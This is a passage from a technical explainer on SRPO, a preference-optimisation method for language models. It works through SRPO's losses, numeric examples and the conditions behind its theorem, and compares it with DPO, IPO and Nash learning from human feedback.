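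The same substitution in IPO is valid only after averaging over pairs drawn independently from μ. In SRPO, the target is the preference between the two answers the rater saw, so the vote's average equals the target for every pair, and the substitution would be valid even if the two answers had not been drawn independently.

### The loss on recorded pairs

As in DPO and IPO, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Each recorded pair counts in both orders, once with y⁻ as the draft and I = 1, and once with y⁺ as the draft and I = 0. The reviser-only loss becomes

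L̂†(π†) = E[ ( 1/2 − β [ b(y⁺|y⁻) − b(y⁻|y⁻) ] )² + ( 1/2 − β [ b(y⁺|y⁺) − b(y⁻|y⁺) ] )² ].

The first squared term trains the reviser to replace the draft when it is the worse answer, and the second trains the reviser to keep the draft when it is the better one. In both terms, the target for the gap in log-ratios is 1/(2β). The dataset has no examples of a rater comparing an answer with itself, but the loss requires only the model's probability of repeating the draft, which the training program can compute by scoring the draft as if it were a revision.

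In the joint loss, the two orders give the same square, and the result is

L̂(π, π†) = E[ ( β [ b(y⁺|y⁻) + a(y⁺) − b(y⁻|y⁺) − a(y⁻) ] − 1 )² ].

The joint loss is close to IPO's. IPO's loss pushes the generator's gap a(y⁺) − a(y⁻) toward 1/(2β), while the joint loss pushes the sum of that gap and the reviser's gap b(y⁺|y⁻) − b(y⁻|y⁺) toward 1/β. If the reviser stayed fixed at its reference, its gap would be zero and the joint loss would be IPO's with β halved.

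The full training loss is L̂α = (1 − α) L̂ + α L̂†. Apart from constants, L̂ is four times the population loss L and L̂† is twice L†, so an α of 0.5 in the training loss corresponds to an α of one third in the population loss. This difference in scale does not matter if the policies can satisfy both identities exactly, but with limited data or a limited network it affects the compromise between them. Anyone who implements the population formula directly and copies α from the paper's experiments will weight the two losses differently from the paper.

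### One pair, with numbers

Take the two summaries of the student's post. The rater preferred y⁺, which mentions the unpaid rent, to y⁻, which mentions only "problems with a flatmate". Suppose that β = 0.1 and that partway through training the models give these invented log-probabilities:

| Answer scored | Draft in the prompt | Trained policy | Reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y⁺ | none | −28 | −30 | a(y⁺) = 2 |
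| y⁻ | none | −17 | −16 | a(y⁻) = −1 |
| y⁺ | y⁻ | −24 | −27 | b(y⁺\|y⁻) = 3 |
| y⁻ | y⁻ | −6 | −5 | b(y⁻\|y⁻) = −1 |
| y⁺ | y⁺ | −7 | −8 | b(y⁺\|y⁺) = 1 |
| y⁻ | y⁺ | −19 | −18 | b(y⁻\|y⁺) = −1 |

The bracket in the joint loss is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, so the joint loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. For the reviser-only loss, the gap is 4 when y⁻ is the draft and 2 when y⁺ is the draft. The squared terms (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 and (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 add up to 0.10. With α = 0.5, the pair's total loss is 0.095. Before training, every log-ratio was zero, so the total was 0.75.

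The same six log-ratios give three separate predictions of p(y⁺ ≻ y⁻). The joint identity gives 0.85, and the reviser identity gives 0.9 with y⁻ as the draft and 0.7 with y⁺ as the draft. At the exact solution, all three would agree. This rater's vote moves each prediction towards 1. If 80% of raters choose y⁺, the votes of the other 20% lower the predictions, and with enough votes all three settle at 0.8. The joint bracket would then be 6 rather than 10, and both of the reviser's gaps would be 3 rather than 5.

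### The training loop

Choi and colleagues start the trained policy at the reference policy. The program then repeats the following steps until training ends:

1. Draw a small batch of recorded pairs.
2. Compute the six log-ratios for each pair.
3. Compute the gradient of L̂α and update the policy with a standard optimiser.

Their version uses one network for both roles.

Training is offline, so neither policy generates text. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the standard RLHF objective isn't differentiable because generating text is a series of discrete choices, so developers typically optimise it with reinforcement learning. The generator–reviser game would have the same problem for both players if it were played directly. SRPO avoids this because its loss scores only fixed texts, so ordinary gradients are enough. Cohere's *Command A* report lists SRPO alongside DPO, IPO and SLiC (Sequence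 Likelihood Calibration) as methods for learning offline from preference datasets. SRPO takes more compute per pair than DPO and IPO, which need only two log-ratios.

### Why the derivation doesn't need Bradley–Terry

DPO and SRPO both start from the formula for the optimal policy in a KL-penalised problem and rearrange it to solve for the score. DPO's score is a hidden reward, so DPO needs Bradley–Terry to link the reward to raters' votes and to cancel Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so cancelling Z(x) doesn't affect either.

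In SRPO, the reviser's score is the preference probability itself, so solving for the score gives a quantity that can be estimated from votes without a link function. But Z(y) doesn't cancel between the two answers in a pair, so the derivation recovers it from the probability that the reviser leaves a draft unchanged or from the generator's solution. About preferences, it assumes only that an answer ties with itself and that p(y' ≻ y) and p(y ≻ y') add up to one. The algebra therefore supports Choi and colleagues' conclusion that their identity holds for all preference probabilities, while DPO's holds only under Bradley–Terry.

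This generality requires a reviser whose distribution depends on the draft, as the earlier majority cycle shows. In that cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The left side of the joint identity is 1/3 for each comparison, so the three equations sum to 1. The generator's terms cancel in this sum because every answer appears once as the winner and once as the loser. The reviser's terms must therefore sum to 1, which means its log-ratio gaps sum to 1/β. This is possible because the reviser has a separate distribution for each draft, so it can favour A given B, B given C, and C given A. A single policy has only one log-ratio per answer, so its gaps around any cycle sum to zero.

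IPO doesn't assume Bradley–Terry either. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) describes the vote in IPO's loss as a coin flip whose probability can come from any underlying human preference. But IPO trains only one policy. In a cycle like this one, if all three answers are equally common in the data and the reference is uniform, that policy gives every answer the same probability. SRPO's generator does the same if the reviser's reference is also uniform, but SRPO's reviser still contains the three two-to-one preferences, and the reviser identity recovers each of them exactly.

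## Which conditions does the reduction need?

Theorem 1 of the SRPO paper states that minimising the combined loss solves the game for any β above zero and any combination weight α from 0 to 1, but this fails when α is exactly 0 or 1. The proof also needs five conditions that the theorem doesn't state: the reference policies must give every answer a nonzero probability, the reviser must take the draft as input and use it, the votes must be sampled without bias from the preference probability, the data must cover the answers, and the network must be able to represent both solutions.

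### A positive β and references that can write every answer

At β = 0 the game still has a solution, the deterministic one that Pásztor and colleagues describe, but minimizing the loss can't recover it. Every policy term in the loss is multiplied by β, so at zero only (p(y' ≻ y) − 1/2)² remains, which doesn't depend on the policy.

A small positive β is enough for the theorem, but the reviser must then move far from its reference. If 80% of raters prefer y' to y and β = 0.01, the reviser's gap b(y'|y) − b(y|y) must reach 0.3/0.01 = 30. Relative to its reference, the reviser must favour the change over the unchanged draft by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion. A factor of about two on each token of a 40-token answer has the same effect, so this is less extreme for text than it sounds.

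If a reference gives an answer zero probability, the log-ratio for that answer is undefined, and the KL penalty prevents the trained policy from producing it. SRPO also needs the reviser's reference to give some probability to returning the draft word for word, because the reviser identity compares every revision with the unchanged draft. Language models meet these requirements in theory because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

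### A reviser that reads the draft and uses it

Choi and colleagues note that if the reviser can't see the draft, their objective becomes the one solved by Nash-MD, an online method in which neither policy sees the other's answer. The reviser's best response then depends on every answer the generator might write, so a vote on one recorded pair no longer gives the preference the formula needs.

A reviser that sees the draft but ignores it also breaks the method, in a way the SRPO paper doesn't discuss. Suppose training changes each answer's log-probability by the same amount whether or not a draft is in the prompt, so that b(y'|y) = a(y'). Substituting this into the two training losses gives

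L̂ = 4β² L_IPO and L̂† = 2β² L_IPO.

SRPO has then turned into IPO for every α, and its solution depends on the behaviour policy as IPO's does.

Even Bradley–Terry preferences require a reviser that uses the draft. Suppose three answers have scores 0, 1 and 2. Under Bradley–Terry, raters prefer the better of two neighbouring answers 73% of the time, and the top answer over the bottom one 88% of the time. If the reviser's log-ratios didn't depend on the draft, the gaps between them would have to add up. Each step would add 23 percentage points to an even 50%, so two steps would predict 96% instead of 88%.

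### Fair votes

The joint identity relies on p(y' ≻ y) and p(y ≻ y') adding up to one. This holds if raters must choose one of the two answers and the answers appear in random order. With a fixed order, a habit of picking the first answer would look like a preference for whatever the developer put first. For this reason, Ye and colleagues randomly switch the order of the two answers when they train a preference model.

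The tie value p(y ≻ y) = 1/2 is a choice about how much to reward the reviser for returning the draft unchanged. Only the reviser identity subtracts this value. A developer who wanted to discourage copying could give an unchanged draft zero reward, but would then have to replace the 1/2 in the reviser-only loss with 0.

Replacing p with single votes requires the average vote on each pair to equal p. Random mistakes turn out to do little harm. If raters mark the wrong answer with probability e on every pair, the average vote becomes

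1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

Dividing both identities by 1 − 2e shows that the fitted policies still solve the original game exactly, but with β/(1 − 2e) as the penalty weight. A 10% error rate therefore has the same effect as increasing β by 25%. Systematic errors are worse because they change which game is solved. If hurried raters favour longer answers, training solves the game for that preference instead, and the change can't be detected from the loss.

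Filtering can also bias the average vote if it drops votes because of their outcome. Dropping pairs because of their texts only changes how often such pairs appear. Suppose 40% of raters prefer y', 10% prefer y and 50% have no preference. Discarding the undecided raters gives p = 0.8, whereas counting each of them as half a vote for y' gives 0.65. The squared loss works with a target of 1/2, so the developer can keep the undecided votes.

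### Does any α from 0 to 1 work?

The game's solution minimises the combined loss for every α, because it brings both the joint loss and the reviser-only loss to zero. Choi and colleagues also call minimising the combined loss "equivalent" to optimising the game, whatever α is. This is true only if no other policies reach the minimum. Their proof doesn't check this condition, which fails in a case with two answers.

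Call the answers A and B, make both references uniform, and write p for p(A ≻ B). The two policies have three free probabilities between them:

- g, the generator's probability of writing A
- s, the reviser's probability of changing B to A
- t, the reviser's probability of changing A to B.

At α = 0 only the joint loss is left. A pair made of the same answer twice adds nothing to it, since the policies' prediction for such a pair is always 1/2. The pairs (A, B) and (B, A) both give the same equation:

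2p − 1 = β [ log(g/(1 − g)) + log(s/t) ].

One equation can't determine the three numbers g, s and t. For any s and t strictly between 0 and 1, some g satisfies it. With p = 0.8 and β = 1, all of the following policies have a joint loss of zero.

| | g | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game's solution | 0.574 | 0.574 | 0.426 |
| Reviser stays at its reference | 0.646 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Generator stays at its reference | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.329 |
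| Generator favours the worse answer | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.110 |

In the last row, the generator writes the losing answer, B, 80% of the time, and the reviser compensates by changing B to A far more often than A to B.

At α = 1 only the reviser-only loss is left, which gives two equations:

p − 1/2 = β log(s/(1 − s)),

1/2 − p = β log(t/(1 − t)).

The reviser's two equations fix s at 0.574 and t at 0.426, but they don't contain g, so any generator is as good as any other. When α is strictly between 0 and 1, the combined loss is zero only if all three equations hold. With s and t fixed, the joint equation gives log(g/(1 − g)) = 0.6 − 0.3, so g = 0.574.

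The same argument works for any number of answers n, provided every pair has a positive chance of appearing in the data. For each draft, the reviser-only loss fixes the ratio of every revision's probability to that of the unchanged draft. Since these probabilities sum to one, this determines the reviser. Once the reviser is known, the joint loss fixes the ratio between any two of the generator's probabilities, which determines the generator. Without the reviser-only loss, there are n² − 1 free probabilities but only n(n − 1)/2 equations. With three answers, for example, there are eight free probabilities and three equations.

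Choi and colleagues set α = 0 "for simplicity" in their simulation with three answers, so the loss doesn't determine the generator, and the policy they report depends partly on where training started and which optimiser they used. In the two-answer case, small gradient steps from the references, with one adjustable log-odds for each probability, end at g = 0.60, while the game's solution is 0.574. The generator still favours the right answer.

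At α = 1 the developer can still recover the generator from the trained reviser, because π*(y) is proportional to πref(y) π†*(y|y)/πref(y|y). This formula gives the relative probabilities of the answers in any list, but not a model that can generate answers directly.

### A network that can represent both solutions

If the policies can minimise both losses at once, the choice of α between the two ends shouldn't matter, because any weighted sum of the losses is then minimised by exactly the policies that minimise both. This remains true with limited data if every probability can be adjusted freely, because the policies that solve the game with the recorded vote shares in place of p then minimise both training losses.

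A real network may not be able to represent the policies the reduction requires. The reviser has to encode a preference model, with a separate preference for every pair of answers, and the generator has to be consistent with it. SRPO uses the same weights for both.

A network with a single parameter shows how α then starts to matter. The example again has two answers, with p = 0.8 and β = 1, but the reviser's reference now returns its draft 90% of the time. At the game's solution, A's log-odds are 0.30 above the reference for the reviser, whichever draft it is given, but only 0.06 above it for the generator, because a reviser that mostly copies leaves little difference between the drafts. The network's parameter is the amount added to A's reference log-odds, and it is the same for both roles. Minimizing the population loss sets it to 0.21 at α = 0, 0.24 at α = 0.5 and 0.30 at α = 1. All three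 values are too high for the generator, and α determines how the error is divided between the roles. At α = 1 the generator doesn't appear in the loss, but training still changes it because the two roles share the parameter.

Limited data can have a similar effect. If some pairs are missing, many policies reach the minimum, and α can influence which of them the optimiser finds. The value of α also changes how quickly each loss falls, which matters when developers stop training early. Choi and colleagues found that α affects their models' win rates.

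### What happens when an answer is missing from the data?

The uniqueness argument needs every pair to appear. In the three-answer example with β = 1, suppose the data never contain y2, the Condorcet winner. The only informative votes then compare y0 with y1, and 99% of them favour y0. The following reviser brings the reviser-only loss to zero:

| Draft | Writes y0 | Writes y1 | Writes y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
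| y0 | 0.062 | 0.038 | 0.900 |
| y1 | 0.558 | 0.342 | 0.100 |

For the joint loss to be zero as well, the generator must produce y1 about 5.5 times as often as y0, although almost every rater prefers y0. The votes fix the ratio between y0 and y1 in each row, but not the probability of y2. The generator's solution depends on that probability because a draft counts as weak if the reviser usually replaces it. IPO would at least fix the ratio of y0 to y1. SRPO can't, because its generator's solution depends on how a draft compares with all possible rivals, including those no rater saw. Training that starts at the references may not end at such policies, but the loss allows them.

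*The Importance of Online Data* proves that DPO and IPO fail in a related way. In its DPO example, the reference policy gives nonzero probability to only two of three possible answers. The trained policy fits the rewards of those two almost perfectly but gives them slightly too little probability, and the remainder goes to the third answer. Since the reference gives that answer zero probability, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite. The loss doesn't reflect this because it includes log-ratios only for recorded answers, as does SRPO's loss. The paper conjectures that other offline methods of this kind share the weakness.

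The paper shows that both methods need global coverage, meaning that the reference gives every possible answer a probability of at least 1/C for some constant C. It proves that DPO then comes within a multiple of C√ε of the best policy, where ε is the average squared error of its implicit rewards on answers like those in the data. This guarantee is weak for text because C is so large. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ sequences of 40 tokens, so C must exceed 10¹⁸⁰. The paper calls global coverage a strong assumption and addresses it by making training partly online. Its method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to DPO's loss. The penalty is computed on answers that the model generates during training, which need no votes.

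### How much data is enough?

Choi and colleagues don't prove how close SRPO gets to the game's solution with a finite dataset, and no such guarantee for its loss appears to have been published. But the uniqueness argument implies a simple guarantee when the list of answers is short and every probability can be adjusted freely. If α is strictly between 0 and 1 and every pair has votes, training solves the game exactly for the recorded vote shares. If every share is within ε of the true preference probability, the most the reviser can gain from any draft, β log Z(y, x), is off by at most ε. The generator's value against a best-responding reviser is then within 2ε of the best possible.

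Ten answers make 45 pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 1,500 independent votes per pair put all 45 shares within 0.05 of the truth with 95% probability. That is roughly 67,500 votes for one prompt, and shares this accurate guarantee a value within 0.1 of the best. β doesn't enter the calculation, but it affects how well the votes determine individual probabilities. At β = 0.01, an error of 0.05 in one share changes a log-ratio gap by 5, which is a factor of about 150.

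Preference datasets usually have one pair per prompt, so a theory for language models has to assume that votes on one prompt carry information about others. The closest results concern the Nash game, in which each policy answers without access to the other's answer, and methods that first fit a preference model to the votes. Ye and colleagues use pessimism, judging each policy by the least favourable preference model that still fits the data. Their error bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. It grows with a coverage coefficient, which is larger when the data give poorer coverage of the solution's answers paired with those of any opponent. They doubt that this coefficient is manageable in practice. In one test, the KL divergence between two Gemma models, the one that generated the data and the one being trained, averaged 456. They conclude that a fixed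 dataset is unlikely to be enough to learn the optimal policy.

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) remove the pessimism and improve the rate, so that halving the permitted error requires about twice as many pairs instead of four times as many. Their proof uses the fact that every candidate solution gives each answer a probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference's. Both SRPO solutions also stay within this factor, since Z(y, x) lies between 1 and e^(1/β). Data that cover the reference therefore cover every candidate too, but the number of pairs in their bound includes a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β. This factor is about 95,000 at β = 1 and about 10³⁵⁵ at β = 0.01, the value Choi and colleagues used for summarisation.

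Some of this difficulty may be unavoidable. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, even under Bradley–Terry, the number of samples needed in the worst case is exponential in 1/β, because the starting model may almost never write the best answer. For all purely offline methods, it adds a lower bound that depends on coverage and the dimension of the problem. These results don't apply directly to SRPO, because they concern the reward-maximising policy and SRPO aims for a different one.

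A weaker requirement would be for the data to cover only the target policy's own answers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) presents PEPO, a pessimistic method whose guarantee requires only this coverage when there are finitely many prompts and answers, whereas DPO's guarantee requires coverage of all policies. But *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that no offline method can have such a guarantee for general preferences, even if the true preference model is known to be one of two. How good a policy is depends on whether some other answer beats its answers, and data covering only its own answers can't show that. A guarantee for SRPO without assuming Bradley–Terry would therefore need broader coverage.

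Offline training can still work when the data leave out good answers, if the network's structure makes it generalize correctly to them. *The Importance of Online Data* gives an example with three answers, described by the features (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1). The third is the best, but the data contain only the first two. The step from the first answer to the second is the same as the step from the second to the third, so when raters prefer the second to the first, DPO correctly raises the probability of the third and lowers the probability of the other two.

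## Does the result depend on which answers were in the dataset?

Choi and colleagues write that SRPO's solution is "completely independent" of the behaviour policy μ, and they present this as a central advantage over DPO and IPO. They argue that the game's objective contains the raters' preferences, the two reference policies and β, but not μ, so μ doesn't appear in the formulas for the best generator and reviser either. μ affects only the loss, where it determines the weight on each pair of answers. At the game's solution the error on every pair is zero, so the weights don't matter. IPO's solution does change with μ, because IPO scores each answer by how often raters prefer it to answers drawn from μ.

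Nash-MD looks for an equilibrium between two policies that don't see each other's answers. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this equilibrium, like SRPO's solution, doesn't depend on μ, but they object that Nash-MD first has to learn a model of the raters from the data.

Some versions of the claim go beyond what the theorem proves. The abstract of the SRPO paper calls the solution independent of "the training task", and *Command A* adds that this independence "ensures greater generalisation and stability in varied deployment scenarios". But the theorem only establishes independence from μ, the distribution of answers to a given prompt. The solution still depends on what the raters prefer, and the theorem doesn't cover prompts on which nobody voted. A model trained on summaries of Reddit posts may also summarise news articles well, but the theorem doesn't predict this.

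### The test with three answers

Choi and colleagues tested the claim on their example with three answers, in which y2 beats both other answers but y0 beats y1 by the widest margin. They drew 10,000 pairs from a uniform μ and another 10,000 from a skewed μ that produces y1 70% of the time and the other two 15% each. They sampled a label for each pair using the probabilities in the preference table, then trained SRPO, IPO and DPO with β = 1 and uniform references. On the uniform data, all three methods gave y2 the highest probability. On the skewed data, IPO and DPO switched to y0, while SRPO still favoured y2.

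The paper plots the probabilities without printing them, but they can be calculated for unlimited data.

| Method | Uniform data (y0, y1, y2) | Skewed data (y0, y1, y2) |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.362, 0.257, 0.382 | 0.392, 0.256, 0.352 |
| DPO | 0.405, 0.069, 0.526 | 0.632, 0.063, 0.306 |
| SRPO (the game's solution) | 0.355, 0.257, 0.388 | 0.355, 0.257, 0.388 |

For IPO, each answer's score is its average win rate against μ. On the skewed data, y0 scores 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.813, and the same calculation gives 0.389 for y1 and 0.705 for y2. The probabilities in the table are the exponentials of these scores divided by their total. y0's win rate is 0.24 higher than y2's against y1, and 0.20 lower against each of y0 and y2. If m is the share of y1 in the data, y0 therefore scores higher than y2 when 0.24m > 0.20(1 − m), which is when m is above 45%. This threshold is the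 same for every β.

DPO has the same threshold, since with a uniform reference it ranks answers by the same average win rates. Its probabilities come from fitting Bradley–Terry scores, which can't match this preference table. On the skewed data, the fit predicts that y0 beats y2 67% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. Only 4.5% of the skewed pairs compare y0 with y2, so a large error on that pair adds little to the training loss.

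The results for DPO also contradict the log-odds formula that Choi and colleagues use to explain them. Under a uniform μ, the average log-odds are 1.25 for y0, −1.90 for y1 and 0.65 for y2, which would give probabilities of 0.63, 0.03 and 0.34. By this formula, DPO should have chosen y0 on the uniform data as well, but Choi and colleagues report that it chose y2. Azar and colleagues derived the formula only for Bradley–Terry preferences, and the preferences in this experiment are not of that kind. The experiment does show that DPO is sensitive to μ, but the formula does not correctly explain why.

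The SRPO result is weaker evidence than it looks because the test used α = 0, where a generator that prefers y0 can also reach zero loss. The selection of y2 therefore depended partly on the optimiser's path from the uniform starting point. Any α strictly between 0 and 1 would have made a better test.

With limited data, μ also affects how precisely each preference can be estimated. Ten thousand skewed pairs include about 450 comparisons of y0 with y2, against about 2,200 in the uniform data. Both numbers are large enough here to estimate the preference well, and Choi and colleagues attribute the small difference between their two SRPO policies to sampling noise. With only 100 pairs, the skewed data would contain four or five such comparisons. With five, y0 would win most of them 16% of the time and would then look like the Condorcet winner. The uniform data would contain about 22 comparisons,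 and the same mistake would happen about 1% of the time.

### When the network can't fit every preference

The independence argument assumes that the network can reduce the error on every pair to zero. If it can't, training trades errors on some pairs against errors on others, and μ determines how much each pair's error counts.

In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that, among the reward functions the network can express, DPO chooses the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by its count in the dataset. The counts don't matter if the network can express the true rewards. Otherwise, they can change which answer ranks highest, even when the preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly and the data are unlimited.

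Their example has three answers with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one parameter θ. The policy gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so making the first answer more likely than the third also makes the second, which is the best, less likely. If most of the data compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises θ to fit those comparisons. The first answer then becomes more likely than the second, and the policy's average reward falls below that of the uniform reference.

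The policy ranks the first answer above the second once the comparison of the first answer with the third is more than about 3.6 times as common in the data as each of the other two comparisons. At θ = 0, each pair pushes θ in proportion to how far its preference is from one half, multiplied by how much θ changes the gap between the two answers. The comparison of the first answer with the third pushes θ up by 0.231, while the second answer's comparisons with the first and the third push it down by 0.462 and 0.381. The calculation gives the same threshold for IPO.

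SRPO can fail in the same way, because it becomes IPO if the network ignores the draft. Such a network with only one parameter would switch to the wrong answer at the same point as IPO. On Choi and colleagues' table, a network that ignored the draft would switch from y2 to y0 when the data became skewed, even if it could freely adjust all three probabilities. Large language models are far more flexible and can use the draft, so they should do better. The synthetic test can't show how much better, because its policies could adjust every probability separately.

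### The reviser's reference takes over the role of μ

Even with a perfect network and unlimited data, the solution depends on how often the reviser's reference writes each answer. The earlier example in which that reference wrote y1 70% of the time had the same weights as the skewed dataset. At β = 1 its normaliser for y0 is

Z(y0) = 0.15e^0.5 + 0.70e^0.01 + 0.15e^0.7 = 0.247 + 0.707 + 0.302 = 1.256.

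The same calculation gives 1.875 for y1 and 1.349 for y2. The generator's probabilities for y0, y1 and y2 are therefore 0.384, 0.258 and 0.358, close to IPO's on the skewed data (0.392, 0.256, 0.352). Both methods favour y0 because it beats y1, and y1 is common in IPO's dataset and in the reviser's reference for SRPO.

A smaller β largely fixes this for SRPO. At β = 0.1, the normalisers are about 188, 3,365 and 34, so the generator's probabilities are 0.15, 0.01 and 0.84. At the same β, IPO on the skewed data gives y0 a probability of 0.74, and lowering β further raises that probability. SRPO recovers because y0's strongest rival, y2, gets more weight as β falls.

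The next table shows how common y1 must be before y0 overtakes y2, assuming that y0 and y2 share the remaining probability equally.

| β | IPO: share of y1 in the data | SRPO: share of y1 in the reviser's reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 46% |
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 45% | all but about 6 parts in 10²⁰ |

At β = 0.01, which Choi and colleagues used for summarisation, the reference would have to give y0 and y2 almost no probability. For text, the relevant probability is the total for all answers that would beat a draft, including every paraphrase, which is much larger than the probability of any single answer. So the game's exact solution is probably fairly robust at this β, though hard to learn from limited votes.

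A reviser's reference can also depend on the draft. In the summarisation experiments, Choi and colleagues give the reviser the post and an "example summary" and ask for a precise and concise summary, without telling it to improve the example. A model prompted this way may often copy the example. Suppose the reference returns its draft 90% of the time and writes each of the other two answers 5% of the time. At β = 1 the generator's probabilities are then 0.338, 0.320 and 0.342, so it has learned almost nothing from the preferences. At β = 0.1 it gives y2 a probability of only 0.55, compared with 0.87 under a uniform reference. Copying doesn't change the order of the answers here, but the generator distinguishes less between them.

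### When the reference was trained on similar answers

Moving the dependence from μ to the reference is still useful, because developers can change the reference without collecting new votes, which they would need to do to change μ. But the reference is usually a model fine-tuned on good answers to the same kind of prompt, and those answers often come from the same source as the preference data.

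For their summarisation experiments, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the reference model on 116,000 human-written summaries from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, and then used TL;DR's 93,000 preference pairs. In a later experiment, they took the fine-tuning data and preference pairs from less similar sources. They fine-tuned the reference model on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and took the pairs from UltraFeedback, whose answers came from various AI chatbots.

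Cohere's process for *Command A* linked the two more directly. Annotators rated two answers sampled from a model, then rewrote the better one unless the ratings were tied or it already had the top rating. The rewrites became the fine-tuning data and also appeared in the preference pairs alongside the sampled answers. A different starting model would have given the annotators different answers to rewrite, which would probably have led to a different reference. If the rewrites are better than the original answers, fine-tuning on them should help the generator, because it makes weak answers rarer in the reference and strong rivals more common.

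Another common approach, which Rafailov and colleagues suggest for DPO when no fine-tuned model is available, is to fine-tune the reference on the dataset's preferred answers. If SRPO used such a reference, μ would affect its solution again. In the three-answer example, the preferred answer in a random pair is y with probability 2μ(y)p(y ≻ μ). For y1 in the skewed data, this is 2 × 0.70 × 0.389 = 0.545. Although y1 loses to both other answers, it makes up more than half of the preferred answers, mostly because so many pairs compare it with itself. The next table assumes that fine-tuning reproduces these frequencies exactly and that both players use the resulting reference, regardless of the draft.

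| | Uniform data (y0, y1, y2) | Skewed data (y0, y1, y2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.398, 0.169, 0.433 | 0.244, 0.545, 0.212 |
| SRPO generator, β = 1 | 0.388, 0.123, 0.489 | 0.294, 0.451, 0.255 |
| SRPO generator, β = 0.1 | 0.113, 0.003, 0.884 | 0.153, 0.017, 0.830 |

At β = 1, changing the data changes SRPO's most probable answer from the best to the worst. IPO gives almost the same result with the same skewed data and reference, with probabilities of 0.309, 0.451 and 0.240. Most of this shift comes from the generator's own reference, since neither method can move far from it at β = 1. But at β = 0.1, SRPO gives y2 a probability of 0.83 on the skewed data, while IPO gives y0 a probability of 0.75.

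A real dataset would rarely compare an answer with itself, and removing those pairs would make y1 less common among the preferred answers. A developer can also test directly whether the result depends on the reference, by solving the game with two different references and the same votes. The SRPO paper doesn't include this test. Both of its synthetic datasets use the same uniform references, so the experiment changes μ but not the references, which take over μ's role in the game.

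## Why are other games between policies harder to reduce?

In SRPO's game, the reviser reads the draft, so votes on one recorded pair directly estimate one quantity in the solution. This is why the game reduces to a regression. In most other preference games, neither policy sees the other's answer. Developers usually solve those games by repeatedly generating new answers and having a model judge them. One recent method also trains SRPO's game this way.

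### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, let two policies, π and π', answer the same prompt simultaneously. The first policy tries to write the preferred answer, and so does the second. With the prompt left out of the notation, the game is

max over π, min over π' of p(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π‖πref) + τ KL(π'‖πref),

where p(π ≻ π') is the average of p(y ≻ y') over y ∼ π and y' ∼ π', and τ is the penalty weight, like β in SRPO.

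In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium when τ is positive. Because the rules treat the players alike, both play the same policy π* at that equilibrium. Without the penalties, no other policy would beat π* more than half the time on average.

To find π*, fix the opponent at π*. Its penalty is then a constant, and the first player maximises

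Σ π(y) p(y ≻ π*) − τ KL(π‖πref),

where p(y ≻ π*) is the average of p(y ≻ y') over y' ∼ π*. This is the KL-penalised problem behind DPO, IPO and SRPO once more, now with p(y ≻ π*) as the score. At equilibrium its solution must be π* itself, so

π*(y) = πref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π*)/τ) / Z.

IPO's solution has the same form, with the behaviour policy μ in place of π* on the right-hand side. IPO therefore finds the best response to the answers in the dataset, while Nash learning finds a policy that is the best response to itself.

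### Why votes on fixed pairs aren't enough

Write a*(y) for log(π*(y)/πref(y)) again. Comparing two answers removes Z:

a*(y) − a*(y') = (p(y ≻ π*) − p(y' ≻ π*))/τ.

IPO can fit an equation like this with single votes because the opponents in its score and the answers in its dataset both come from μ. In the Nash equation, the opponents come from π*, the policy that training is supposed to find.

The difference can be large. In the earlier example with y0, y1 and y2, a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the Nash policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.133, 0.038 and 0.829. Against uniformly drawn answers, y0 wins 60% of the time, mostly because it beats y1 so often. Against the Nash policy it wins only 35%, because its opponent is usually y2. A regression on uniform data would therefore fit 60%, when the correct target is 35%.

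Reweighting the data doesn't solve this. A developer could weight each pair by π*(y')/μ(y') so that the opponents in the dataset resembled draws from π*, but these weights also depend on the unknown policy. Using the current policy instead makes the weights change throughout training. Either way, the weights require the probabilities of μ, which developers often don't have, and the ratios would vary enormously for long texts.

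No identity can express p(y' ≻ y) through the Nash policy alone, whereas the joint identity expresses it through SRPO's two policies. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with the same probability q, and the reference is uniform. The Nash policy is then uniform whether q is 0.51 or 0.99, so q can't be recovered from it. SRPO avoids this problem by storing the preferences in its reviser. Adding such a reviser to the Nash game wouldn't be enough, because the Nash policy depends on an average over its own answers, while SRPO's generator depends only on log Z(y), which can be recovered from one of the reviser's probabilities.

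A fixed dataset with enough votes on every pair determines the Nash policy. The developer can fit a preference model to the votes and then solve the game for that model, which Ye and colleagues describe as the natural offline approach. They warn that the second stage may push the policy towards answers that the preference model overrates. Unlike SRPO, this two-stage method also requires the developer to solve a game after the regression.

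### Self-play as a sequence of simpler updates

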